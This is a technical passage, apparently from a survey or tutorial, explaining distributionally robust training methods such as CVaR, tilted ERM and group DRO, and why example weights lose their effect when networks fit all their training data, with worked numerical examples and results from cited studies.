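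Protection against large shifts also requires more data. For ordinary training and moderate forms of DRO, the error from sampling only n examples shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. For one of the more cautious objectives that Duchi and Namkoong analyse, this error shrinks as 1/∛n in the worst case, so halving it takes eight times as many. The objective depends on rare, high losses, and a small sample may contain hardly any of them.

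### A smooth alternative

CVaR gives an example just below the threshold no weight at all. Tilted ERM, which Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) propose in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, avoids this abrupt cut-off. Its objective is

(1/t) log[ (1/n) Σᵢ exp(tℓᵢ) ]

and its gradient weights each example in proportion to exp(tℓᵢ). As t approaches zero the objective becomes the mean, and as t grows it approaches the highest loss. For positive t, this is also a form of DRO in which the adversary pays a penalty for moving away from P. The table shows the weights for the five losses from the earlier example.

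| Loss | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.4 | Tilted, t = 1 | Tilted, t = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0% | 6% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0% | 7% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0% | 8% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 50% | 16% | 13% |
| 2.4 | 20% | 50% | 63% | 3% |
| Value of objective | 0.80 | 1.70 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Li and colleagues prove that, for models such as linear and logistic regression, raising t from zero never increases the highest loss at the solution that minimises the tilted loss, and never decreases the average loss there. In the journal version, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021), they note that neural networks do not satisfy the proof's assumptions, although tilting also worked well on neural networks in experiments.

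A negative t gives less weight to the examples with the highest losses, which helps when those losses come from wrong labels. With 40% label noise on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, t = −2 raised test accuracy from 71.9% to 76.8%. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, later proved guarantees for negative t when the training data contain outliers. Li and colleagues also combine a positive tilt between groups, which upweights the groups with high losses, with a negative tilt within each group, but this requires someone to define the groups.

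### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

The guarantee covers every possible subgroup, most of which don't correspond to any real group. In the invented dataset of 10,000 examples from the first section, the 100 rare cases had a loss of 2.0 and the 200 mislabelled examples a loss of 3.0. At α = 1%, all the weight would go to mislabelled examples. The CVaR of 3.0 would still be a valid upper bound on the rare cases' loss. DORO, a later variant, limits this problem by first discarding some of the highest-loss examples.

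Hashimoto and colleagues expect their bound to be tight when all members of a group have about the same loss. It is loose when a group with a low average loss contains a few members with very high losses, because the objective then concentrates on those members.

Classification adds a more basic difficulty. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied DRO in which U contains all distributions within a given f-divergence of P, a broad family of distance measures that includes chi-squared. They proved three results:

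1. If the loss is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a classifier with a lower ordinary error rate also has a lower worst-case error rate, as long as the worst case is below 100%. The two objectives then have the same best solutions.
2. If training uses a standard loss such as cross-entropy, the model can represent any function and the true distribution is known, some robust solution predicts the same labels as the ordinary optimum. This theorem also requires the function that defines the divergence to be differentiable.
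3. With finite data and a limited model that outputs a single score, any point where robust training can settle is also one where ordinary training can settle under some steeper loss. For two-class problems, under mild conditions, this steeper loss still aims for the best classifier on the training distribution, but is more sensitive to outliers.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the CVaR of the zero-one loss, meaning its average over the worst fraction α of examples, is the error rate divided by α, capped at 1. All errors have the same loss, so the CVaR depends on how many examples are misclassified but not on which ones.

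With cross-entropy, CVaR can change the predicted probabilities without changing the predicted labels. Suppose 90% of the examples with a given input have label A and 10% have label B. At α = 0.5, CVaR can at most double an example's weight, so the B examples' share of the weight rises from 10% to 20%. The best prediction gives A a probability of 0.8 under CVaR and 0.9 under ERM, but the predicted label is A in both cases.

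These results do not rule out better accuracy on real groups. On Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background makes 240 errors on the training images, all in the two rare groups. A classifier with 240 errors spread evenly would have about 95% accuracy in every group. Both classifiers have the same CVaR of the zero-one loss at every α, although the first has a worst-group accuracy of zero. A robust method therefore needs some further assumption to favour the second.

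Zhai and colleagues get around the result by choosing at random among several models for each prediction. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate, and at least four of them are right on every example. A single model has a zero-one CVaR of 1 at α = 10%, because it gets every example in its worst tenth wrong. Choosing among the five at random keeps the average accuracy at 90% but lowers the CVaR to 0.2, because each example has at most a one-in-five chance of an error.

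Hu and colleagues instead let the adversary change only the shares of groups that the user defines. They compared this with ERM and unrestricted DRO, using linear models on eight datasets. Unrestricted DRO had a higher ordinary error rate than ERM on all eight. On a satellite image dataset, its ordinary error was 30.8%, compared with 25.2% for ERM, and its error under the worst shift in class proportions was 47.9%, compared with 39.5%. On a dataset of letters, letting the adversary change only the class proportions lowered the error under such a shift from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%.

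### What CVaR selects in practice

In their study of Just Train Twice, Liu and colleagues also trained networks with CVaR and tracked which images made up the worst-off fraction during training. They chose the α that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. For Waterbirds, this was 0.2, about 17 times the share of training images that show waterbirds on land, the group on which ERM does worst.

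That group reportedly made up between 1% and 10% of the selected examples, and the proportion fluctuated during training. The upper figure is hard to reconcile with the chosen α, which selects a fifth of the training set, or 959 images. Even if all 56 waterbirds on land were selected, they would make up less than 6% of those images. At some points the selection contained as few as 20% of the group's images. This instability probably helps explain why CVaR raised worst-group accuracy only from 72.6% to 75.9%. Training on the selected images lowers their loss, so other images replace them, and an image outside the selection has no influence on training until its loss is high enough again.

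On MultiNLI the best α was 0.5, and the worst group made up less and less of the selection as training continued. CelebA is a better test of the guarantee because the best α there was 0.00852, exactly the share of blond men in the training set. A perfect selection would have been exactly those 1,387 images, but CVaR selected only 13% of them. The other 87% of the selected images came from groups on which ERM was already more accurate.

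## Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group DRO averages the loss within each group, so its loss differs between a Waterbirds classifier whose 240 errors all fall in the two rare groups and one whose 240 errors are spread evenly. The worst-group loss is 1 for the first classifier and about 0.05 for the second, whereas the CVaR of the zero-one loss is the same for both. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. The adversary can change only the groups' shares of the data, so all examples within a group have equal weight.

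### From mixtures to single groups

Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g. The adversary chooses a weight q_g for each group, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The objective is

min over θ of [ max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ) ]

The sum is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the highest of them. It equals the highest when that group has all the weight. Therefore

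max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ) = max over g of L_g(θ)

If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 2.0 and the second makes up a share q of the data, the average loss is 0.2 + 1.8q, which is highest at q = 1, where it equals 2.0. A low worst-group loss therefore guarantees a low average loss however the groups' shares change, provided the data within each group keeps the same distribution. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses this property for medical data, where each group consists of patients who had the same combination of tests, and the shares may shift as clinical practice changes.

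Group size does not appear in the objective. The 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

### The online algorithm

One way to minimise the worst group's loss is to find the worst group at every step and train only on it. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings, so they change the weights gradually instead. Each step works as follows:

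1. Draw a group g, with equal probability for each group, and then draw an example from it.
2. Compute the example's loss ℓ and multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move the parameters θ against the gradient of ℓ, multiplied by the learning rate and by q_g.

In practice each step uses a mini-batch. Training takes about as long as ordinary training, with a difference of less than 5%.

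Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 2.0, both weights start at 0.5, the step size is 0.1 and every step updates both weights. The first update multiplies the first weight by e^0.02 ≈ 1.02 and the second by e^0.2 ≈ 1.22. After renormalisation, the second weight is 1.22/(1.02 + 1.22) ≈ 0.54. If the losses stay fixed for ten updates, the total factors are e^0.2 and e^2, and the second weight reaches 0.86. In real training, the extra weight should lower the second group's loss, so its weight grows more slowly. The weights stop changing once the losses are equal.

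Sagawa and colleagues prove that after T steps of the algorithm, the average of all the parameter values so far has an expected worst-group loss that exceeds the best possible one by at most a constant divided by √T. Halving this bound takes four times as many steps. The constant grows slightly faster than the number of groups, so doubling the number of groups requires more than four times as many steps for the same guarantee.

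The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters, which is false for neural networks. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that most guarantees for DRO are still limited to convex problems. It proves one for a non-convex case, a single neuron trained on data with arbitrary label noise, but this guarantee only brings the loss within a constant factor of the best achievable worst-group loss. Deep networks have no comparable guarantee.

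### Why fixed weights can fail

Weighting each group by the inverse of its frequency minimises the loss on a mixture in which all groups have equal shares. This can leave some groups with a much higher loss than others, because groups of the same size may differ in difficulty.

For convex losses, there is always a set of fixed weights that leads to the group DRO solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. For non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist, as Sagawa and colleagues show with a one-parameter model and a dataset of two points. The best compromise, θ*, gives a worst-case loss of 0.6. Two other settings, θ₁ and θ₂, each fit one point well but have a loss of 1.0 on the other. The weighted average loss is lowest at θ₁ or θ₂ for any choice of weights.

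To see why, suppose the two points both have a loss of 0.6 at θ*, while their losses are 0 and 1.0 at θ₁, and 1.0 and 0 at θ₂. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.6 at θ* and 0.5 at both θ₁ and θ₂. Giving the first point more weight lowers the average at θ₁ further, and giving the second point more weight does the same at θ₂. This could not happen if the losses were convex, because neither loss could then be above 0.5 halfway between θ₁ and θ₂.

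### Results with regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, fixed upweighting that sampled the groups equally, and group DRO on three datasets. For all the networks, they chose from several regularisation settings, including early stopping and, for the image datasets, a strong penalty on large parameters. Group DRO depends on such regularisation because a network that fits all its training data has almost no loss in any group.

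| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, upweighting | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

On the image datasets, most of the improvement over ERM came from weighting the groups equally, which fixed upweighting also does. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was higher than fixed upweighting's by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA. These accuracies have standard errors of 1.1 to 2.8 points, which don't include variation between training runs, so neither difference is conclusive.

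The lead of 12.9 points on MultiNLI is much clearer. Equal sampling draws each pair in the smallest group, entailment with a negation word, about 23 times in as many draws as there are training examples. Yet in Liu and colleagues' experiments, ERM did worst on a different group. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can lower a small group's weight once its loss is low.

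### Adjusting for group size

Group DRO minimises the worst training loss, but a small group's test loss may be much higher than its training loss. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest, even with a strong penalty on large parameters. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term to each group's loss:

L_g(θ) + C/√n_g

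Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group, and C is a constant chosen on validation data. At C = 2, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The two groups' adjusted losses are equal when the waterbirds' training loss is 0.23 lower than the landbirds'. The term doesn't depend on θ, so it leaves each group's gradient unchanged and affects training only through the group weights. Under ERM it would just add a constant to the objective.

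The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gap varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. If the constant C is too large, the adjustment overcorrects. At C = 4, the small Waterbirds groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

The adjustment may account for group DRO's lead over upweighting on Waterbirds. Without it, group DRO reached 84.6% with the strong penalty and 86.0% with early stopping, while upweighting reached 88.0%. However, the upweighted network was chosen from a wider search over settings.

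### Is balancing enough?

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) argue that much simpler methods do nearly as well. They tested resampling with equal group shares, and subsampling, which discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. Subsampling leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and selected the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

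| Dataset | ERM | Resampling groups | Subsampling groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

ERM did far better than in the earlier comparison, so group DRO's advantage over it shrank from 27.7 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds and from 41.1 to 7.2 on CelebA. Group DRO's lead over balancing came entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group DRO averaged 81.3%, the same as resampling and slightly less than subsampling's 82.2%. Subsampling was also about seven times faster per pass through the data.

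The researchers used group labels to choose the settings even for the ERM networks in this comparison. When they chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

The MultiNLI result is the best reply to the objection, and it agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues found. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Negation words appear in only about 7% of the training pairs, so a network has to learn other features to do well on the rest. Fully balancing the groups by subsampling removes a fairly mild correlation but keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Resampling has a similar effect when training stops early, because the network has then seen only some of the pairs in the large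 groups. Group DRO can make a smaller correction, so Youbi Idrissi and colleagues expect it to help most when the spurious correlation does not dominate the data.

More recent comparisons also give mixed results. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared group DRO with deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on data with balanced groups. Group DRO usually produced larger gains but took longer to converge. On one artificial dataset, it corrected about half of the minority examples but reduced accuracy on the majority groups. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that balancing groups when retraining the last layer consistently improved worst-group accuracy, although the result depended on the balancing method (subsampling, resampling or weighting).

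### Choosing the groups

Both balancing and group DRO depend on the right choice of groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the groups leave out the attribute that causes the errors. One of their four tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They selected the training images so that the diagnosis correlated with the presence of a pacemaker. The correlation held for 95% of one sex's images and 80% of the other's.

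ERM learned to rely on pacemakers, which were spuriously correlated with the diagnosis, and its accuracy differed between the sexes. Grouping the images by pacemaker and diagnosis and giving all four combinations equal weight removes the correlation. No weighting of the sexes can remove it, because between 80% and 95% of the images follow the correlation in any mixture of the two.

The other tasks had the same structure, with a spurious attribute and a second attribute, such as smiling in CelebA. The table gives accuracy on the worse-performing of the second attribute's two groups, averaged over group DRO and resampling.

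| Groups used in training | Lower accuracy | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Spurious attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Both attributes and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Including the spurious attribute in the grouping was therefore the best way to help the groups defined by the second attribute. The small declines relative to ERM are within the variation between runs, but grouping by the second attribute alone worsened a separate measure of overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Alloula and colleagues conclude that a difference in accuracy between groups is not enough reason to train on those groups.

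Imperfect group labels did less damage. Performance fell when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but it stayed above that of ERM. A related attribute can also substitute for a missing one. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Group DRO then had 64 groups, but it still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

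Splitting groups further had no significant effect in Alloula and colleagues' experiments, but they split each group into only a few parts. Very fine splits leave few examples per group. For instance, if the 1,387 blond men in CelebA were spread over the 32 groups with blond hair in the lipstick experiment, there would be about 43 per group on average. A large network can easily memorise so few images. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, address this by training most of the network with ERM and applying group DRO only to the last layer, on separate data. The last layer has far fewer parameters, so it is less likely to overfit the small groups.

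Overlapping groups are also difficult to handle, because common implementations give each example a single group label, even though the objective allows an example to belong to several groups. A CivilComments comment can mention any combination of eight identities, which with the two labels makes 512 possible combinations. To train group DRO, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues merged the identities into one attribute that records whether a comment mentions any of them. This leaves four groups of reasonable size, but a group's average loss can then be low even when the loss on comments about one religion is high. The merging may be one reason group DRO did no better than balancing on this dataset.

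### Groups that training cannot improve

Even correctly chosen groups can cause problems if some have a much higher minimum loss than others. Suppose 20% of the labels in one of two groups are random flips that the network cannot predict. The lowest cross-entropy it can reach on that group is about 0.50, while the other group's loss can approach zero. The noisy group sets the maximum, so reducing the clean group's loss from 0.49 to 0.01 doesn't change the objective. If the losses stay 0.5 apart, a step size of 0.1 makes the noisy group's weight more than 100 times the clean group's after 93 updates.

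In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) trained a linear classifier on three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, after flipping 20% of the training labels in the first group. Group DRO trained only on this noisy group, and its worst-group test loss was 0.35. The loss was 0.25 with their own method, which favours the group whose gradient most reduces the average loss over all groups. All three groups followed the same underlying rule, so training on the noisy group still helped the clean ones. The harm could be greater if the groups had less in common.

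In another test, the groups had slightly different rules and contained 499, 499 and 2 examples. Group DRO gave half the weight to the group with two examples. Its worst-group test loss was 0.77, compared with 0.59 for the alternative. Piratla and colleagues designed these tests to expose weaknesses in group DRO. The guarantee for their own method covers the average of the group losses, not the highest.

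Losses can also differ for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In speech recognition, longer recordings tend to have a higher total loss, so a language with long recordings may look harder than it is. *CTC-DRO* (2025) reports that, in one case, group DRO raised the error rate on the worst language, Cantonese, from 66.9% to 105.4%, and the average over all languages from 19.5% to 38.8%. The rate counts wrong, missing and extra characters, so it can exceed 100%. Its proposed method matches recording lengths across languages and smooths the maximum over groups.

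Another remedy is to limit the weights. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) found that standard group DRO worsened the results of three of the four language models they trained to classify messages between patients and clinicians. Their version tracks a running average of each group's loss, raises the weight only of persistently hard groups, and caps the increase. It improved the results of all four models. The cap keeps an unlearnable group from taking nearly all the weight, but such a group is persistently hard, so it can still receive the maximum increase. The C/√n adjustment does not solve this problem either, because it depends only on a group's size.

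## Why weights can stop mattering when a network fits all its training data

Group DRO's need for strong regularisation is one case of a wider problem. Once a network fits all its training data, multiplying the losses by weights may no longer change what it learns. The argument has four steps:

1. A large enough network can reach a loss near zero on every training example, including the rare and mislabelled ones.
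2. Losses are never negative, so a weighted sum of them with positive weights is zero exactly when every loss is zero.
3. Weighted and unweighted training therefore have the same best solutions. Group DRO shares them too, because the highest group loss is then also zero.
4. Many parameter settings fit all the training data but give different predictions on new examples. The optimiser determines which of them training reaches.

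Weights can still help if they change the outcome of the last step. Whether they do depends on the loss function and on how long training continues.

### Squared loss

When a linear model trained with squared loss can fit all its training data, the example weights make no difference to the final result. Suppose a model with three parameters predicts θ·x, and its two training inputs, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both have a target of 3. Many parameter settings fit both examples exactly, including (3, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 2). Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so gradient descent from zero can only reach points of the form a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1). Fitting the targets requires 2a + b = 3 and a + 2b = 3, so a = b = 1 and training ends at (1, 1, 2). Changing the example weights changes the path gradient descent takes, but it ends at the same point because the weights don't appear in these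 two equations.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove this for any number of linearly independent inputs. The weights can even change at every step, as in group DRO, provided all the training errors go to zero. In a small test on six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), ERM, fixed weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

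### Cross-entropy and the maximum margin

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it even after every example is classified correctly. For a linear classifier with parameters θ and two classes, labelled −1 and 1, the margin of an example x with label y is m = y(θ·x), which is positive if the classifier is right. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), is the two-class form of cross-entropy and is close to e^(−m) when m is large. If some θ classifies every example correctly, doubling it doubles every margin and lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore enlarges θ without limit, and only the direction of θ affects the predicted labels.

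In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove that this direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, which is the solution of a support vector machine. Its boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This happens because gradients shrink exponentially with the margin. Suppose two examples have margins of 1 and 2 when θ has length 1. At length 10 their margins are 10 and 20, and the first example's gradient is about e^10 ≈ 22,000 times larger than the second's. Giving the second a weight of 21 still leaves a ratio of about 1,000, so the nearest examples eventually determine the direction almost alone.

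Giving an example a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times. Copies of a point do not move the maximum-margin boundary, because they do not change which examples are nearest to it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extends this result to any positive weights within fixed bounds.

A dataset with one point per class shows how the effect of weighting fades during training. The negative point is at x = −1 and the positive point, which has a weight of 21, is at x = 1. The classifier's score is θx + b, and the loss is e^(−m), where m is the score times the label (±1). With small steps, b settles at ½ log 21 ≈ 1.52, while θ keeps growing. The boundary is at −b/θ, which is −0.30 when θ = 5, −0.15 when θ = 10 and −0.08 when θ = 20. The boundary therefore approaches zero, where it would be without weights.

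This takes a very long time, because θ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Reaching θ = 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching θ = 10. Soudry and colleagues find the same slow rate in general. Over t steps, the loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically falls only as 1/log t. The weights can therefore still affect predictions long after the training loss is tiny.

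The theory is less complete for neural networks. Zhai and colleagues show that, with the squared loss, weighted and unweighted training give nearly identical predictions in very wide, fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. Their proof assumes that each example's weight converges to a positive value, but CVaR can give some examples zero weight. With cross-entropy, the parameters grow and the linear approximation fails, so their result for wide classifiers requires a penalty on large parameters.

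### How the effect fades in practice

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used class weights from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Early in training, the share of test images that the network classified as dogs depended strongly on the weights. By the end, it had no clear relationship to them. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect of the weights faded on CIFAR-10.

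The networks trained with different weights also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of them gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 82% figure is based on majority votes from nine networks per weighting, which removes some random variation.

Flipping 5% of the training labels hardly changed the result, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. Once it has fit them, rare and mislabelled examples both have almost no loss, so you can't use the training loss to tell either from common examples.

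Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to stabilise, but practitioners usually train BERT on such a task for three or four. Weights can therefore matter in training runs of the usual length, even if they would eventually stop mattering.

An ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss, preserved some of the effect of weighting examples. This agrees with the theory, since the penalty stops the parameters from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, does not limit parameter size and did not preserve the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, preserved some of it, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

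### Group DRO with and without strong regularisation

In the group DRO paper, Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO under three training regimes. The standard regime regularised the image networks with batch normalisation and a small ℓ2 penalty, and BERT on MultiNLI with dropout. The strong-penalty regime multiplied the ℓ2 coefficient by 10,000 on Waterbirds and by 1,000 on CelebA. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

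| Training regime | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

The CelebA and MultiNLI results fit the zero-loss argument well. With standard settings, ERM and group DRO both classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples correctly, and group DRO had almost no advantage on test data. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brought no improvement in this regime, but on Waterbirds it was 16.9 points better than ERM, even though both networks had 100% training accuracy.

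A network can classify every training example correctly and still have nonzero loss, so the group weights may still have been affecting the Waterbirds network when training ended. Batch normalisation and the small penalty may also have contributed to its gain, but the CelebA network had both and showed no gain. The Waterbirds exception remains unexplained, and is a reason not to treat perfect training accuracy as proof that weights have stopped mattering.

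Stronger regularisation can prevent a network from fitting every training example, so it fits some at the expense of others. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group's *training* images correctly, while group DRO reached 97.5%. Group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was 63.3 points higher than ERM's under the same penalty, but part of that gap arose because the penalty lowered ERM's accuracy. Group DRO's gain over the 60.0% that ERM achieved under standard settings was 24.6 points.

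Zhai and colleagues prove that a penalty makes a difference in wide networks only if it noticeably raises the training loss. With the squared loss, if the penalised network's training loss is below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most a multiple of √ε, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the network gets wider. Training accuracy can remain high even when the loss rises. Group DRO with the strong penalty still had an average training accuracy of 99.1% on Waterbirds.

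### Larger networks and smaller datasets

If weights lose their effect once a network can fit everything, making the network larger could harm rare groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) by weighting all groups equally and varying the size of the model. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. The error rose above 60% for networks large enough to reach zero training error, even though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, a small classifier on top of a fixed network's features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while the best classifier with zero training error had 42.4%.

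Their explanation is that training favours solutions that require the network to memorise fewer examples. Suppose one Waterbirds classifier relies on the background, so it must memorise the 240 images in the two rare groups. Another relies on the bird's shape but misjudges 10% of the images, so it must memorise about 480. Training would then favour relying on the background. Upweighting the rare groups makes their errors add more to the loss but doesn't change the number of images to memorise.

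Subsampling does change that number. If each group has only 56 images, the background rule misclassifies 112 of the 224 and the shape rule about 22, so the second solution now requires less memorisation. These error rates are invented, but the theory has the same structure. In a linear model, memorising an example requires larger parameters, and the maximum-margin classifier separates the data with the smallest parameters.

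On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best network trained on all the data with weights, which was also the smallest, had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Their average errors were nearly equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Byrd and Lipton found that subsampling a class had a lasting effect on predictions, while weighting the loss to correct the imbalance did not.

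Subsampling has the largest advantage when a big network trains until it fits all its training data, but it did about as well as resampling in the comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues.

### Preserving the effect of weights

Early stopping and heavier penalties both preserve the effect of weights, but they make its size hard to control. A weight of 21 has a strong effect after five epochs, a weaker one after 50, and perhaps none after 1,000. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose a penalty or stopping time that produces the intended weighting, but offer no principled answer. In practice, researchers try several settings and choose one using validation data.

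Another option is to train fewer parameters. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting when only the last layer is retrained and that layer is too small to fit every example. In this setting, the weights still matter at convergence.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, change the loss function instead. They trace the problem to cross-entropy, which declines exponentially at large margins. Their loss declines polynomially, for example as 1/m once the margin m exceeds 1. In the example with points at −1 and 1, the margins then grow in proportion to the cube roots of the weights. The positive example ends up 2.76 times as far from the boundary as the negative one, so the boundary settles at −0.47 and stays there as θ grows.

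Because of the cube root, the usual weights may also be too small. If one class has 10 times as many examples as the other, the standard correction is to give the smaller class a weight of 10. For a simplified problem with two clusters of data, Wang and colleagues prove that a weight of about 10³, or 1,000, balances the classes under the 1/m loss. Under suitable conditions, the test error then goes to zero as the problem grows, while the maximum-margin classifier's error stays at least 1/8.

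They also trained neural networks on two small datasets, continuing after the networks reached 100% training accuracy. One dataset had ten times as many cats as dogs, and the other was a 2% sample of CelebA with only 33 images in its smallest group. With weights, the new loss consistently beat cross-entropy, by up to nine points of test accuracy. Weights larger than the standard ones helped further, although training became unstable before the weights reached the cubic values. Early stopping improved results for both losses, and the new loss then had a statistically significant lead only on the cats and dogs.

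Other methods adjust the classifier's scores inside the loss. Adding a constant for each class turns e^(−m) into e^(−m + c), which equals e^c × e^(−m). This is the same as applying a weight of e^c, so its effect fades as any other weight's does. Multiplying the scores, however, has a lasting effect. If the loss uses half of the positive example's margin, training keeps pushing towards a margin twice as large for that example, and the boundary settles at −0.33.

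The vector-scaling loss combines both adjustments. On the cats and dogs, it reached only 58.6% accuracy when Wang and colleagues tuned it within the published range of settings. A wider search raised its accuracy by 10 points, to two points above their own polynomial loss. Such losses can work as well as the polynomial loss, but they need careful tuning.

### Language models that see most text once

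The first step of the zero-loss argument usually fails in language-model pretraining. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and trains on most of its text only once. Many contexts also have several plausible continuations, so even a perfect model would have a loss well above zero. Improving predictions on one kind of text can then worsen them on another, and weights affect the compromise. Xu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. When no such classifier can separate all the data, the weights determine the solution on the inseparable part, however long training continues.

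Weights could also become unnecessary with unlimited data and a model that can represent the true distribution, because ordinary training then already leads to the right probabilities. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) therefore favors equal weights in that limit. With finite data, the paper treats a weight above 1 as upsampling a token and a weight of zero as removing it.

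*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) tests loss weights more directly. It trained language models on 30 billion tokens with a 7:1 mixture of knowledge and mathematics text, varying only the weighting rule. Its automatic rule gives each domain a weight inversely proportional to the square root of its loss, so the domain with the higher loss gets less weight. The weights settled near the 1:2 and 1:3 ratios from earlier runs with fixed weights, and the final result was competitive with the fixed 1:2 run. This supports using loss weights in pretraining, but not the assumption that the hardest text should get the most weight.

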